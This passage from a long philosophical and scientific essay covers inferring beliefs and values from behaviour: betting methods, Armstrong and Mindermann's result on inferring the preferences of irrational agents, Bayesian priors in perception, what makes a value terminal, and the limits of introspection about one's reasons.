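One remedy is to ask the husband about imaginary situations in which the probabilities are given, so he doesn't have to use his own beliefs. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a method of this kind, which Baccelli examines in detail. The husband imagines lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", each with a stated chance of success. Suppose that when the chance is even, an extra $50 if she lives appeals to him exactly as much as an extra $100 if she dies. A dollar is then worth half as much to him if she dies as if she lives. His real bets seemed to show that he thought her survival twice as likely as her death, but his values account for that factor of two, so his credences are equal.

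But the observer is no longer relying only on behaviour, because the husband can't choose between a world in which his wife has lived and one in which she has died, or choose as if he had beliefs that he lacks. He has to report what he would prefer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in a similar way. If he is right, a person who doubts that she can report her values correctly can't avoid that doubt by inferring them from her bets instead.

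Tsakas disagrees and proposes a way to keep using ordinary bets. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover. Because she would enjoy money more if he recovered, her bets on his recovery don't reveal her credence. Now suppose he is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of receiving the drug and otherwise a placebo, and she cares only whether he recovers, not which treatment he received. The observer offers her bets on which treatment he received that count only if he recovers. If he does, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he received. The observer then offers her the same bets, but they count only if he stays paralysed.

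Suppose these bets show a credence of 2/3 that he received the drug if he recovers, and 1/4 if he doesn't. Her overall credence that he received it is 1/2. If r is her credence that he will recover, then

(2/3) × r + (1/4) × (1 − r) = 1/2

so r is 0.6. Her credence in recovery given the placebo is then 0.6 × (1/3) / 0.5, or 0.4, and this is the credence she would have had if there had been no trial.

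The method replaces the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers with the assumption that, given his health, she doesn't care which treatment he received. The new assumption is much easier to believe, although it would fail if the drug had side effects. Tsakas compares this to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers also replace an implausible assumption with a more defensible one. He assumes she has a definite credence to discover, and the equation holds only if her credences are coherent. If she handles conditional probabilities badly, the equation still produces a number, but that number may not be her credence.

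Other proposals use different kinds of choice. Jacques Drèze considered agents who can influence which state occurs, so their efforts to bring about a state are evidence of how much they want it. This method can't help with the surgeon's opinion if he has no influence on whether his wife survives. Jay Lu proposed observing how choices change when the observer supplies information. Tsakas considers this approach promising but likely to need a lot of data.

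### Agents who make mistakes

So far, the observer has assumed that the person maximizes expected utility. But real people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so the observer has to use their behaviour to work out both what they value and how they go wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by two things. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and so represents her values. A planner is a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which says what she does in every situation. All her rationality and all her biases belong to the planner:

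planner(reward) = policy

They assume that the observer knows her policy completely, so further observation would add no information. They prove that even then, every reward function is compatible with her policy, because there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

Consider a woman who buys a croissant every morning and sometimes regrets it. At least four accounts fit her behaviour equally well.

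| How she decides | What she values | Does she make mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, but with a weakness for whatever smells good | Pleasure and long-term health | Sometimes |
| By a fixed routine that ignores her values | Nothing | No, because nothing matters to her |
| By taking the most rewarding action at each moment | Doing exactly what she in fact does | Never |
| By taking the least rewarding action at each moment | Avoiding exactly what she in fact does | Always |

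The last three accounts look absurd, and a scientist would normally dismiss absurd theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't work here. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the simplest account that fits the woman's behaviour produces a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function yields her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into "she does this whatever she values". The other two absurd accounts are just as easy to build, so none of the three can be much more complex than the simplest account that fits.

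A second argument is that the woman's behaviour also fits an account in which she has the opposite values. This account reverses the sign of every reward in the sensible account, and its planner reverses the sign again before doing anything else. In this account the woman wants misery and illness, but pursues them so incompetently that she behaves exactly as she does in the sensible one. The account is longer than the sensible one by little more than two minus signs.

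Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. A sensible account has to state how strong each bias is. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant numbers, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an account of a person's errors would have to include such details. Judgements about what counts as an error also vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one individual as she hears more arguments. If the conjecture is true, preferring simplicity would lead the observer to an absurd account. If it is false, he would still have no reason to prefer the sensible account to its opposite. (The measure depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language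 in which the sensible account was the shortest. But he would have to know which account was sensible in order to design it.)

A mistake here could be serious for anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if the helper can't rule out any reward function, whatever he does may fall short of the best he could have done for her by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

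Added assumptions about how she decides can restore an answer. Many researchers assume noisy rationality, which means that a person chooses better options more often, at rates that depend on how much better they are:

P(she chooses A) / P(she chooses B) = e^(value of A − value of B)

If she picks a croissant over a bun on 88 mornings out of 100, the ratio is about 7.3, so the croissant is worth about 2 units more to her. This rules out the opposite account, because a noisily rational person who hated croissants would seldom buy them. But the assumption treats errors as random, so if she buys the croissant every morning against her better judgement, the observer will conclude that she values it very highly.

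Other researchers allow for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate the bias and the values together. This can work well if the observer has chosen the right biases. But someone still has to decide that a person's pull towards immediate pleasure is a bias in her planning and not one of her values. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions, and hold that observing behaviour could never establish them. They don't regard the project as hopeless, because people often agree when they judge what others want and where they go wrong. People must therefore share assumptions of this kind. If researchers could identify a small set of these assumptions, they might infer the rest from data.

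Behaviour isn't the only evidence that could help decide between the accounts in the table, since they describe different processes. If a neuroscientist found that the woman's brain compares expected pleasures before she reaches the counter, that would count against the account on which she follows a fixed routine. This seems a good reply to the most extreme versions of the problem. However, the neuroscientist would still have to decide which parts of the process represent what she values and which distort it, and activity that drives her towards the croissant could belong to either.

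### Priors in perception

Perception looks like a more promising place to find priors. An experimenter can show someone thousands of stimuli, knows the correct answer each time, and doesn't have to work out how much she values money. Many psychologists and neuroscientists treat perception as Bayesian inference, in which the brain combines noisy sensory signals with a prior about what the world is usually like.

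*The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter on computational neuroscience, points out that testing whether behaviour is Bayesian requires knowing the prior, likelihood and utility function the brain uses. Experimenters can try to impose these. In one urn task, a participant learns that the experimenter will choose urn A with probability 0.4 and urn B with probability 0.6. She sees one marble from the chosen urn and reports how likely it is that the marble came from A. Across many such experiments, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. They gave roughly the right weight to the prior but too little to the marble.

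This tendency would mislead anyone who calculated a prior from the answers. Suppose the marble is twice as likely to come from urn A as from urn B, and a participant gives this evidence half its proper weight on the researchers' logarithmic scale. She multiplies her prior odds of 0.4/0.6 by √2 instead of 2 and reports a probability of about 0.485. An observer who assumes she updated correctly divides her reported odds by 2 and infers a prior of 0.32, although the experimenter gave her a prior of 0.4.

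In other experiments, the participant learns what to expect from experience. When people estimate the lengths of lines or the durations of sounds, their estimates tend to drift towards the average of what they have encountered. A simple Bayesian model predicts this:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (noise variance + prior variance)

If the lines average 10 cm, the signal indicates 14 cm and w is 0.75, the estimate is 13 cm. But a weight of 0.75 could come from a prior variance of 3 and a noise variance of 1, or from 6 and 2, so the size of the drift alone doesn't determine the prior. The variation in her answers from trial to trial can help distinguish these cases. When she sees the same line repeatedly, the model predicts that her answers will have a standard deviation of 0.75 cm in the first case and about 1.06 cm in the second.

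Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli used this combination of bias and variability in a 2006 study of visual speed. Moving patterns look slower when their contrast is low. A prior that favours slow motion would explain this, since a faint pattern gives a noisier signal and so the prior has more influence. Observers judged which of two drifting patterns was faster while the speeds and contrasts varied. Stocker and Simoncelli estimated each observer's prior from the errors and consistency of these judgements, without assuming its shape. The estimated priors were highest at slow speeds and declined as speed increased, but less steeply at high speeds than a bell curve would.

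Varying the contrast separates an observer's prior from the noise, but not from how bad she considers each kind of error, which was also the problem in the betting cases. Suppose she has to decide whether a faint object is moving slowly or quickly. She might have a prior of 0.8 for slow and treat both errors as equally bad, or have a prior of 0.5 and treat mistaking a slow object for a fast one as four times as bad as the opposite error. She would give the same answer to any given signal in both cases, because her choice depends only on the product of how probable each speed is and how bad it would be to mistake it for the other. Researchers usually assume a simple loss function. That is plausible in a laboratory, where errors matter little, but evolution may have shaped the visual system in settings where some errors were far more dangerous than others.

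If perceptual priors are core priors, one might expect them to resist a few hours or days of new experience. Two studies tested this by training people. In 2004, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst examined the assumption that light comes from above. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump to someone who assumes the light is overhead, and like a hollow to someone who assumes it comes from below. Participants first judged such discs at various orientations, which showed where each person assumed the light to be. During training they could also touch the shapes, which felt consistent with light from a different direction. Afterwards, when they judged by sight alone, the direction they assumed had moved towards the one in the training. It had also moved in a different task, judging how light or dark a surface was, so it is unlikely that they had only learned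 new answers to the training discs.

Grigorios Sotiropoulos, Aaron Seitz and Peggy Seriès (2011) did something similar with the expectation of slow motion. When only the middle of a moving line is visible, its direction is ambiguous. A line tilted at 45 degrees and moving sideways at 8 degrees of visual angle per second then looks the same as one moving at right angles to itself at about 5.7. Someone who expects slow motion should favour the second interpretation, and people often do when the lines are faint or appear briefly. Over several days, the researchers showed one group slow-moving lines and another group fast-moving ones. The group that saw fast motion became more likely to see the lines moving in their true direction rather than at right angles to themselves, as they would if their expectation of slow motion had weakened.

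Both results suggest that assumptions which seem basic can depend on evidence. The assumption that light comes from above is a prior when a person judges a particular disc, but it is a posterior relative to what that person has seen and felt before. The training may have left a deeper prior unchanged, as a defender of core priors could argue, such as one about how often the direction of light varies between places. But the observed shift is consistent with many such priors, and also with training having simply replaced one assumption with another.

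### Whether Bayesian models can fit anything

Some illusions are the opposite of what the simple model predicts. If two objects have equal mass, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger objects usually weigh more, so a prior based on experience should make the larger one feel heavier. People's judgements of orientation are similarly biased away from common orientations. *The Bayesian brain* says such results appear "rather disastrous" for Bayesian models if taken at face value, then explains how modellers have accommodated some of them. Bias away from common values, for example, is consistent with Bayesian inference under certain assumptions about how the brain encodes magnitudes. More complicated analyses of the weight illusion take density into account.

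In a 2012 paper, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis criticised this practice in general, calling many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories". They argued that modellers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the utility function after seeing the data to make a model fit almost any result. A good fit is then weak evidence that people reason in a Bayesian way. They added that modellers seldom check whether a non-Bayesian theory would fit just as well.

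Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in the same year that Bowers and Davis had confused the Bayesian framework with the models built in it. The framework is a language for stating theories, and no single experiment could refute it, but a model with a particular prior makes predictions that can fail. They also denied that Bayesian modellers generally claim that people are optimal. A typical model describes the problem the mind has to solve and what a good solution would look like given certain assumptions.

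The reply is convincing as a defence of the research, but it gives less reason to think that the fitted prior exists in anyone's head. If the prior is one adjustable part of a description, another modeller may describe the same person with a different prior and a different account of her noise or costs. An estimated prior therefore deserves less confidence when the modeller had more freedom to adjust the description.

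The explanation that *The Bayesian brain* gives for the urn task leaves the modeller some freedom, though not unlimited freedom. It supposes that changing one's mind is costly, so a participant balances accuracy against effort. The best compromise is to use Bayes' rule with a weakened likelihood:

new credence ∝ likelihood^(1/(1 + λ)) × prior

Here λ is the penalty on effort, and can't be negative. With λ = 0 she updates perfectly, and with λ = 1 she takes the square root of the likelihood, as in the calculation above. A modeller can fit any degree of under-reaction by choosing λ. But the weight can never exceed 1, so a participant who consistently overreacted to the marbles would refute this model.

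A stronger test is to predict something that the modeller did not use in choosing the prior. The model of length and duration estimates implies that a noisier signal should produce a larger drift towards the average. Researchers have increased the noise by showing stimuli more briefly, adding visual noise and making people wait before they answered, and *The Bayesian brain* reports that the drift grew in each case. The light-from-above study passed a similar test, since training on shape changed judgements in a task about lightness. A prior that works across tasks is more than an artefact of fitting one curve. But it still describes the person only in combination with the modeller's assumption about how much each kind of error matters to her. If that assumption is the same in both tasks, success in the second won't show whether it is right.

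## What makes a value terminal

An observer could learn exactly how much the woman at the bakery wants her croissant and still not know whether she wants it for its own sake. She might like the taste, or she might want an excuse to talk to the baker. Since she can value a thing in both ways at once, it helps to split the value she places on it into two parts:

total value = value for its own sake + value borrowed from what it brings about

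Suppose that seeing a friend is worth 10 units of utility to a woman, and that the advice and dinners she expects from him account for 6. The other 4 are terminal. If he stopped cooking and giving advice, she would visit less eagerly, but she would still visit. Something is a terminal value for her if she values it at all for its own sake, however much she also values it for what it brings her.

The definition of a terminal value concerns what a reasoner values, which may differ from what is good. A miser can value coins for their own sake even if nobody should.

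### Ends, natures and stubborn wants

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that people often merge two separate contrasts. The first is between ends, which people value for their own sake, and means, which they value for the sake of something else. The second is between things that have value because of their own nature and things whose value depends on how they relate to something else. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes the traditional view that the two contrasts coincide, because anyone who values a thing as an end must value it for its own nature.

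Shelly Kagan's well-known counterexample is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that people could reasonably value that pen for its own sake, even though an identical pen from the same workshop might matter to nobody. If Kagan is right, people can value the pen as an end because of its history rather than its nature.

People also call a value terminal to mean that it is psychologically basic, in that no earlier want produced it or no argument could shift it. This is different from being wanted for its own sake. A man who grew up poor may be unable to stop worrying about money, although he wants it only for safety. Someone who took up birdwatching last spring may do it for no further reason and lose interest by winter.

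| What someone wants | For its own sake? | Because of its own nature alone? | Hard to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be free of pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To preserve Lincoln's pen | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| To watch birds, since last spring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money, after a poor childhood | No | No | Yes |

Only the first of these columns decides whether a value is terminal.

### Asking why until the reasons run out

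The usual way to look for a terminal value is to keep asking for reasons. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, David Hume (1751) imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. He might also say that he needs his health for his work, works to get money, and wants money for the pleasure it buys. Hume argues that such a chain of reasons can't go on forever, so something must be desirable on its own account.

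A chain of reasons could also run in a circle. Suppose a builder wants health only because it lets him work, and wants work only because his wages buy the food that keeps him healthy. If each is worth half as much to him as the thing it leads to, then health is worth a quarter of itself. Only zero equals a quarter of itself, so neither is worth anything to him. Now suppose that health is also worth 6 units to him for its own sake:

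health = 6 + ½ × work

work = ½ × health

Health is then worth 8 and work is worth 4. The circle adds to the value of health but could not have created it. This supports Hume, as long as some value is lost along the way. (If each were worth exactly as much as the other, the circle would be consistent with any value at all.)

A person who values anything probably has some terminal value, but it is harder to say which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of someone who thinks it good to help people in need because it is good that their needs are met. If asked why that is good, she might reply that it just is, or she might say that it brings them pleasure and give no further reason. Both replies are natural, but her terminal value is either that people's needs are met or that they feel pleasure, depending on which she gives.

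Most people can say what they want money for, but their answers may not include anything they want for its own sake. An accountant might say that he works late to earn more, wants to earn more so that he can live near the office, and wants to live near the office so that he can work late. These reasons form a circle, so more questions will help only if he thinks of a reason outside it, such as wanting his colleagues' respect.

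Asking why someone values a friendship can go a step too far. A woman who says she sees her friend because it makes her happy may be describing an effect of the friendship, not her aim. If she would refuse a pill that made her equally happy without him, happiness was not all she wanted. It may also be a mistake to look for one thing at the end of the chain of reasons. The blogger tsvibt argues in *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on AI design, that a human value is not a single item in the mind. Caring about a friend includes noticing him more readily in the street and having skills and habits that work better in his company. If all of these disappeared, meeting him might produce only a brief warmth.

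When people trace their reasons for wanting knowledge, they tend to stop too early. Someone who reads about the moons of Jupiter may say that she just wants to know. But she doesn't want to know how many bricks there are in her street, so she doesn't value knowledge as such. If she changes her answer to "knowledge of things that matter", she is relying on some other value to decide what matters.

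Honesty is harder still. Asked why she doesn't lie, the same woman may say that lies destroy trust and that people need trust in order to cooperate. Yet she won't tell a dying man a comforting lie that nobody could ever discover. Perhaps she values honesty for its own sake and didn't mention it. Or perhaps she follows a strict rule because she doesn't trust herself to judge each lie on its merits, in which case honesty is instrumental even though she rarely thinks about its purpose. The word "honesty" also leaves open whether she would tell one lie to stop five other people from lying. If she would not, what she values is her own truthfulness, not the amount of honesty in the world. (Whether people report their reasons correctly at all is a further problem.)

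When someone is asked repeatedly why she wants something, she often ends with a phrase like "a good life". It is hard to ask why she wants that, but only because the phrase fits almost anything. It doesn't help her choose between two jobs, for example, if she can picture a good life with either.

In a survey published in 1973, the psychologist Milton Rokeach had respondents rank 18 "terminal" values, including freedom, national security and a comfortable life, and 18 "instrumental" ones, including being honest, ambitious and polite. He called a value terminal if it described a state to reach and instrumental if it described a way of behaving. Honesty therefore counts as instrumental even for someone who would never lie, whatever the consequences, and national security counts as terminal even for someone who wants it only to be safe. The rankings can show which values a person puts first,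 but not which ones she wants for their own sake.

### Imagining the thing by itself

Another test is to imagine the thing without its consequences. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed asking which things would be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". *value theory* (2014) describes a strict version of this test, which asks whether a universe containing only one state would be good. Moore used imagined worlds like this to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought hedonists had to prefer a world of nothing but pleasure to a world with slightly less pleasure that also had knowledge, love and beauty. He found that preference absurd, but a committed hedonist would not.

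To use the test on her own values, a person has to be able to take away a thing's consequences and leave the thing itself. She can do this with a pleasant sensation. But if she takes away the help, the conversations and the shared history from a friendship, what remains is hardly a friendship, so her indifference to it doesn't show whether she values friendship for its own sake. Likewise, in an otherwise empty universe, nobody would ever have signed anything with Lincoln's pen. *Value Theory* also describes a looser view, on which a state's intrinsic goodness is the share of the world's goodness located in it, whatever that goodness depends on. On this view the pen could be intrinsically good, but imagining it in an empty universe would not be the right way to test that.

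The test also assumes that her feelings respond to the scene as described. A miser who pictures gold that will never buy anything may still feel pleased, because he has spent years associating gold with what it buys. Someone else may picture honesty in a world where it has no effects and feel nothing, because the scene is too strange to take in.

A person can test whether she values a friendship only for its benefits by imagining two lives that feel the same to her, with the same dinners and the same good advice, but in one of them her friend secretly despises her. If she prefers the life with the real friend, she cares about more than the benefits. She has to set aside the thought that she might find out, because finding out would make the two lives feel different.

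Doubts about such tests led Monroe Beardsley to reject intrinsic value altogether. He argued that even if something had it, nobody could know, so the concept can play no part in reasoning about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that being unable to know whether something has intrinsic value doesn't show that nothing has it. Similarly, a person may have terminal values even if she can't tell which of her values are terminal.

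### Ends with a condition attached

*The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, by Miles Tucker, quotes Korsgaard's example of a mink coat. She points out that people who want a mink coat won't exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka is warmer. They may list the coat alongside adventure, travel or peace of mind among the things they want. Yet if people never felt the cold, nobody would think about coats. Korsgaard concludes that we can value some things for their own sakes on the condition that they are useful.

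Tucker argues that neither the coat nor the pen can have value as an end. Kagan thinks the pen does, because of what it helped to bring about. Tucker objects that being useful is valuable only because something else is, so the pen's value is derivative, and the value of an end cannot be. One might reply that a value is derivative only if it comes entirely from other things. Tucker answers that a knife would then have value as an end too, since its usefulness depends partly on its shape. He thinks the pen has sentimental value instead.

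This seems a serious objection to the claim that the pen is good as an end, but a weaker one to the claim that someone values it as an end. The coat's usefulness may explain why someone cares about it without being the thing she values. If she wanted only warmth, she would take the parka. If she values the coat for its own sake on the condition that coats are useful, she will refuse the parka but lose interest in the coat if cold winters disappear. A utility function can represent this, for instance by assigning 5 to owning the coat in a world with cold winters and 0 in a world without them. Moore's test would wrongly imply that she doesn't value the coat as an end, because it removes the condition along with the coat's consequences.

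Korsgaard thinks that merging the two contrasts leads to a similar mistake about pleasure. Suppose a man cares about a symphony only as long as he enjoys it. The mistake is to infer that the symphony is merely his means to pleasure. His enjoyment could instead be a condition for his valuing the music, in which case a different and equally pleasant evening would not be a full substitute.

### Ends that still need filling in

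Some ends are too indefinite to act on. In his 1994 book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, the philosopher Henry Richardson argues that people can reason about such ends by specifying more exactly what they involve. Suppose a mother wants to be a good parent and her son wants to climb a tall tree. Before she can choose whether to let him, she has to decide whether being a good parent here means keeping him from harm or letting him learn to judge risks. Either answer is a view of what good parenting is, rather than a means to it.

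Once a mother has decided, she may want her son to judge risks for himself, and want this for its own sake. She may not have wanted this before. If her other convictions clearly favoured independence, she may have worked out something she was already committed to. If they fitted both answers equally well, she made her goal more definite by choosing, and questioning her the day before would not have revealed the goal she now has.

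tsvibt gives an example that nobody could specify fully in advance. A person who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to settle new questions, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. She has no view about what it should decide. Someone could work out a ranking of outcomes from the parliament's decisions, but would have to wait for those decisions or simulate the debates in detail. Her value is definite, but it is a value about how to decide, and a list of outcomes would describe it badly.

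### Means that become ends

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a motive can outlive the purpose it once served, which he called functional autonomy. A man might go to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Needing money explains why he became a sailor, but it no longer explains why he wants to sail.

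The banker may instead want the excitement, in which case sailing is still a means, though to a new end. Or he may just have a habit. The American philosopher John Dewey held that habits often continue after people have forgotten or rejected the reason for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a food that a society avoids long after anyone remembers why. It would help to know whether the banker, having noticed that he no longer needs the wages, is glad that he still longs for the sea or would rather lose the longing. If he would rather lose it, he probably doesn't value sailing for its own sake, though being glad of it wouldn't prove that he does.

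People can also acquire ends on purpose. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Schmidtz discussed ends that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. For example, a student who wants something to live for might take up medicine. This only works if she comes to care about medicine for its own sake. If her patients were merely a means to having a purpose, she would be just as willing to replace them with anything else that gave her one, and she would not have found much of a purpose. Her wish for something to live for explains why she became a doctor, but not why she now sits up all night with a patient.

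Her commitment might go further and become a life goal. A life goal is an objective that a person wants for its own sake, protects from change and pursues in every part of her life, always looking for better ways to achieve it. A doctor who works hard to save lives but never thinks about it outside the hospital doesn't have saving lives as a life goal, even if she values it for its own sake. So a person can have terminal values without any life goals. A life goal is probably easier to recognize in oneself than other terminal values, since it takes so much deliberate effort, but this is partly because the person has made it so definite. Her effort isn't evidence that the goal was there before she adopted it.

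### Dewey's continuum

Dewey thought it a mistake to sort values into fixed ends and mere means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dewey, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. The lake now seems much less attractive. In Dewey's view, she cannot judge what an end is worth until she knows what it would take to reach it and what would follow if she did.

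An ideal agent could accept all this without changing any terminal value. Suppose reaching the lake is worth 5 to her, an injury is worth −50, staying put is worth 0, and she has a 0.2 chance of falling while crossing. Setting out across the log is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6, so she stays. She has learned something about the ditch, but her utilities haven't changed.

The example of a man buying a suit supports Dewey's view better. The man usually cares more about price and durability than about style, but he needs this suit for job interviews. Dewey held that he can't simply rely on his usual priorities, because he doesn't know how much style matters to him until he sees actual suits and thinks about what he will use them for. In deciding, he may come to like style more than he did. If he keeps choosing stylish suits after he has the job, his reasoning about means has given him a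 new end. Until then, one could still say that style is only a means to getting the job.

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey also warned that even an end like health or honesty becomes "frozen and isolated" when people treat it as complete in itself, and that this can lead to fanaticism. McDonald quotes his view that the care a person takes over the means is a better measure of how much they value an end than their praise for it. By that standard, a man who says health is everything to him but never exercises values it less than he claims.

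The standard objection is Hume's regress again. If we must judge every end by its consequences, and those consequences by further consequences, we can never begin. The woman at the ditch turned back only because she already cared about not being hurt. Treating ends and means as a continuum can also hide differences between them. Dental drilling is a means to healthy teeth, but nobody wants healthy teeth in order to have them drilled, and most people would skip the drilling if they could.

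Dewey accepted part of this objection. He granted that a judgement eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear", which the person does not question at that moment. But she may question it at another time, perhaps because of what happened when she acted on it. This reply seems right as far as it goes. Hume's argument shows that a person takes some end for granted whenever she deliberates, but not that she takes the same end for granted every time. The woman may take her safety for granted at the ditch, and next year weigh it against her child's.

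Terminal values may therefore be relative to a stage of reasoning, much as the posterior after one coin toss is the prior for the next. The man's liking for style can result from his thinking about interviews and then be a starting point when he next buys a coat. If he then asks himself why he wants a stylish coat, he may find no further reason and conclude that his liking for style is basic, when he has only forgotten the reasoning that led to it.

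The comparison between beliefs and values fails when their original support disappears. Under the ur-prior rule, someone who loses her evidence for a belief should return to the credence she would have without it. There is no accepted equivalent for values. For example, the banker has lost every reason he once had for going to sea, but it isn't clear that he should stop wanting to go.

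## What introspection reports about reasons and values

A banker who longs for the sea is probably right that he longs for it. To find out whhe wants to sail for its own sake, he has to know whether he wants it for something else, such as excitement or the company of other sailors. He can ask himself why he wants to go, and he will no doubt come up with an answer, but the answer helps him only if it is true.

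Someone describing his own mind may report a feeling ("I miss the sea"), an attitude ("life at sea is better than life in an office") or the cause of a choice ("I bought the boat because I was bored"). He has introspective access to one of these if he can report it correctly without inferring it from his own behaviour. Access to one doesn't guarantee access to the others, since a man can feel a longing clearly and be wrong about what caused it. Much of the research concerns causes, because an experimenter can vary a possible cause and check whether people notice its effect.

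### Causes that people miss

In the best-known study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, along with several of their other studies and a long review of earlier work.

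In another of their studies, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were later more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason for their answers, although nearly all could still recall the pairs. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some pairs no student claimed an influence, and for others many more students claimed one than the pair could have affected. Even the students who were right that a pair had influenced them may therefore have been guessing.

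People can also get cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and rigid and distrustful in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and said that these had made them dislike him. They could report both the irritation and the dislike, but they were wrong about the cause. Most viewers of the warm version found the same accent attractive, so his cold manner had made the others dislike it.

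Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices using theories about what usually causes what. Shoppers say they chose a pair of stockings for its softness and deny that its position mattered, because only softness seems a plausible reason to prefer it. On this account, people are right whenever the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Someone hit by a stranger will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, but an observer could give the same explanation without any access to the victim's mind. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found something similar when they studied people who overhear an emergency. Each witness was less likely to help when there were more witnesses, yet the witnesses insisted that the others had made no difference. People who only heard a description of the experiments also said that the presence of others would make no difference.

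Nisbett and Wilson granted that a person knows what she is attending to and what she currently senses, and that she knows more than an observer does about her emotions, evaluations and plans. They doubted her knowledge of the processes that produce these states. They cite an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays opposing their own views. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write shifted towards the position in their essay. When the researchers asked these students what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion, while a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. The first group could report their current opinion but not that it had changed. Someone trying to recall her prior could easily make the same mistake.

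How often people are wrong is another matter. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, so a high error rate in their studies says little about the rate in everyday life. (They add, disarmingly, that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the people themselves were.)

Ben Newell and David Shanks made a more basic objection in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. They argued that a fair test of awareness has to ask about whatever drove the decision, soon afterwards, with questions reliable and sensitive enough to bring out what the person knows. They thought the stocking study failed this test because position was probably not the direct cause of the choice. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right, and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the last, will tend to finish with the one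 on the right. She can truthfully deny that she chose it for its position. The interviewers should have asked how she compared the pairs. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that such a shopping habit might explain the result.

Studies of a card game suggest that detailed questions can reveal knowledge that less detailed ones miss. In 1997, Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to avoid losing decks before they could say which decks were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well usually knew enough about the decks to explain their choices.

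*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about the stocking case also misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. This seems right about at least some shoppers' answers. A shopper who says that the fourth pair felt softest is wrong about the stockings and doesn't know why they felt that way, but she may be describing the feeling correctly. These objections are a weaker defence of the students who disliked the teacher, because they were asked about the influence that the experiment had established and got its direction backwards.

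### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study can't identify which shoppers gave a false reason, because some would have picked the same pair in any position. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could identify individuals. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and had them point to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

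People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. They did no better when the two women looked very different. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Some explanations could only have been about the wrong photograph, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as a reason. Others fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had picked her because she smiled. Independent raters compared explanations of swapped photographs with explanations of genuine choices and found no difference in how confident, detailed or emotional they were. How convincing a person's explanation sounds, even to herself, is therefore poor evidence that it is true. The experiment doesn't establish the more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention,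 that people normally invent their reasons, because a true explanation can sound exactly like a false one.

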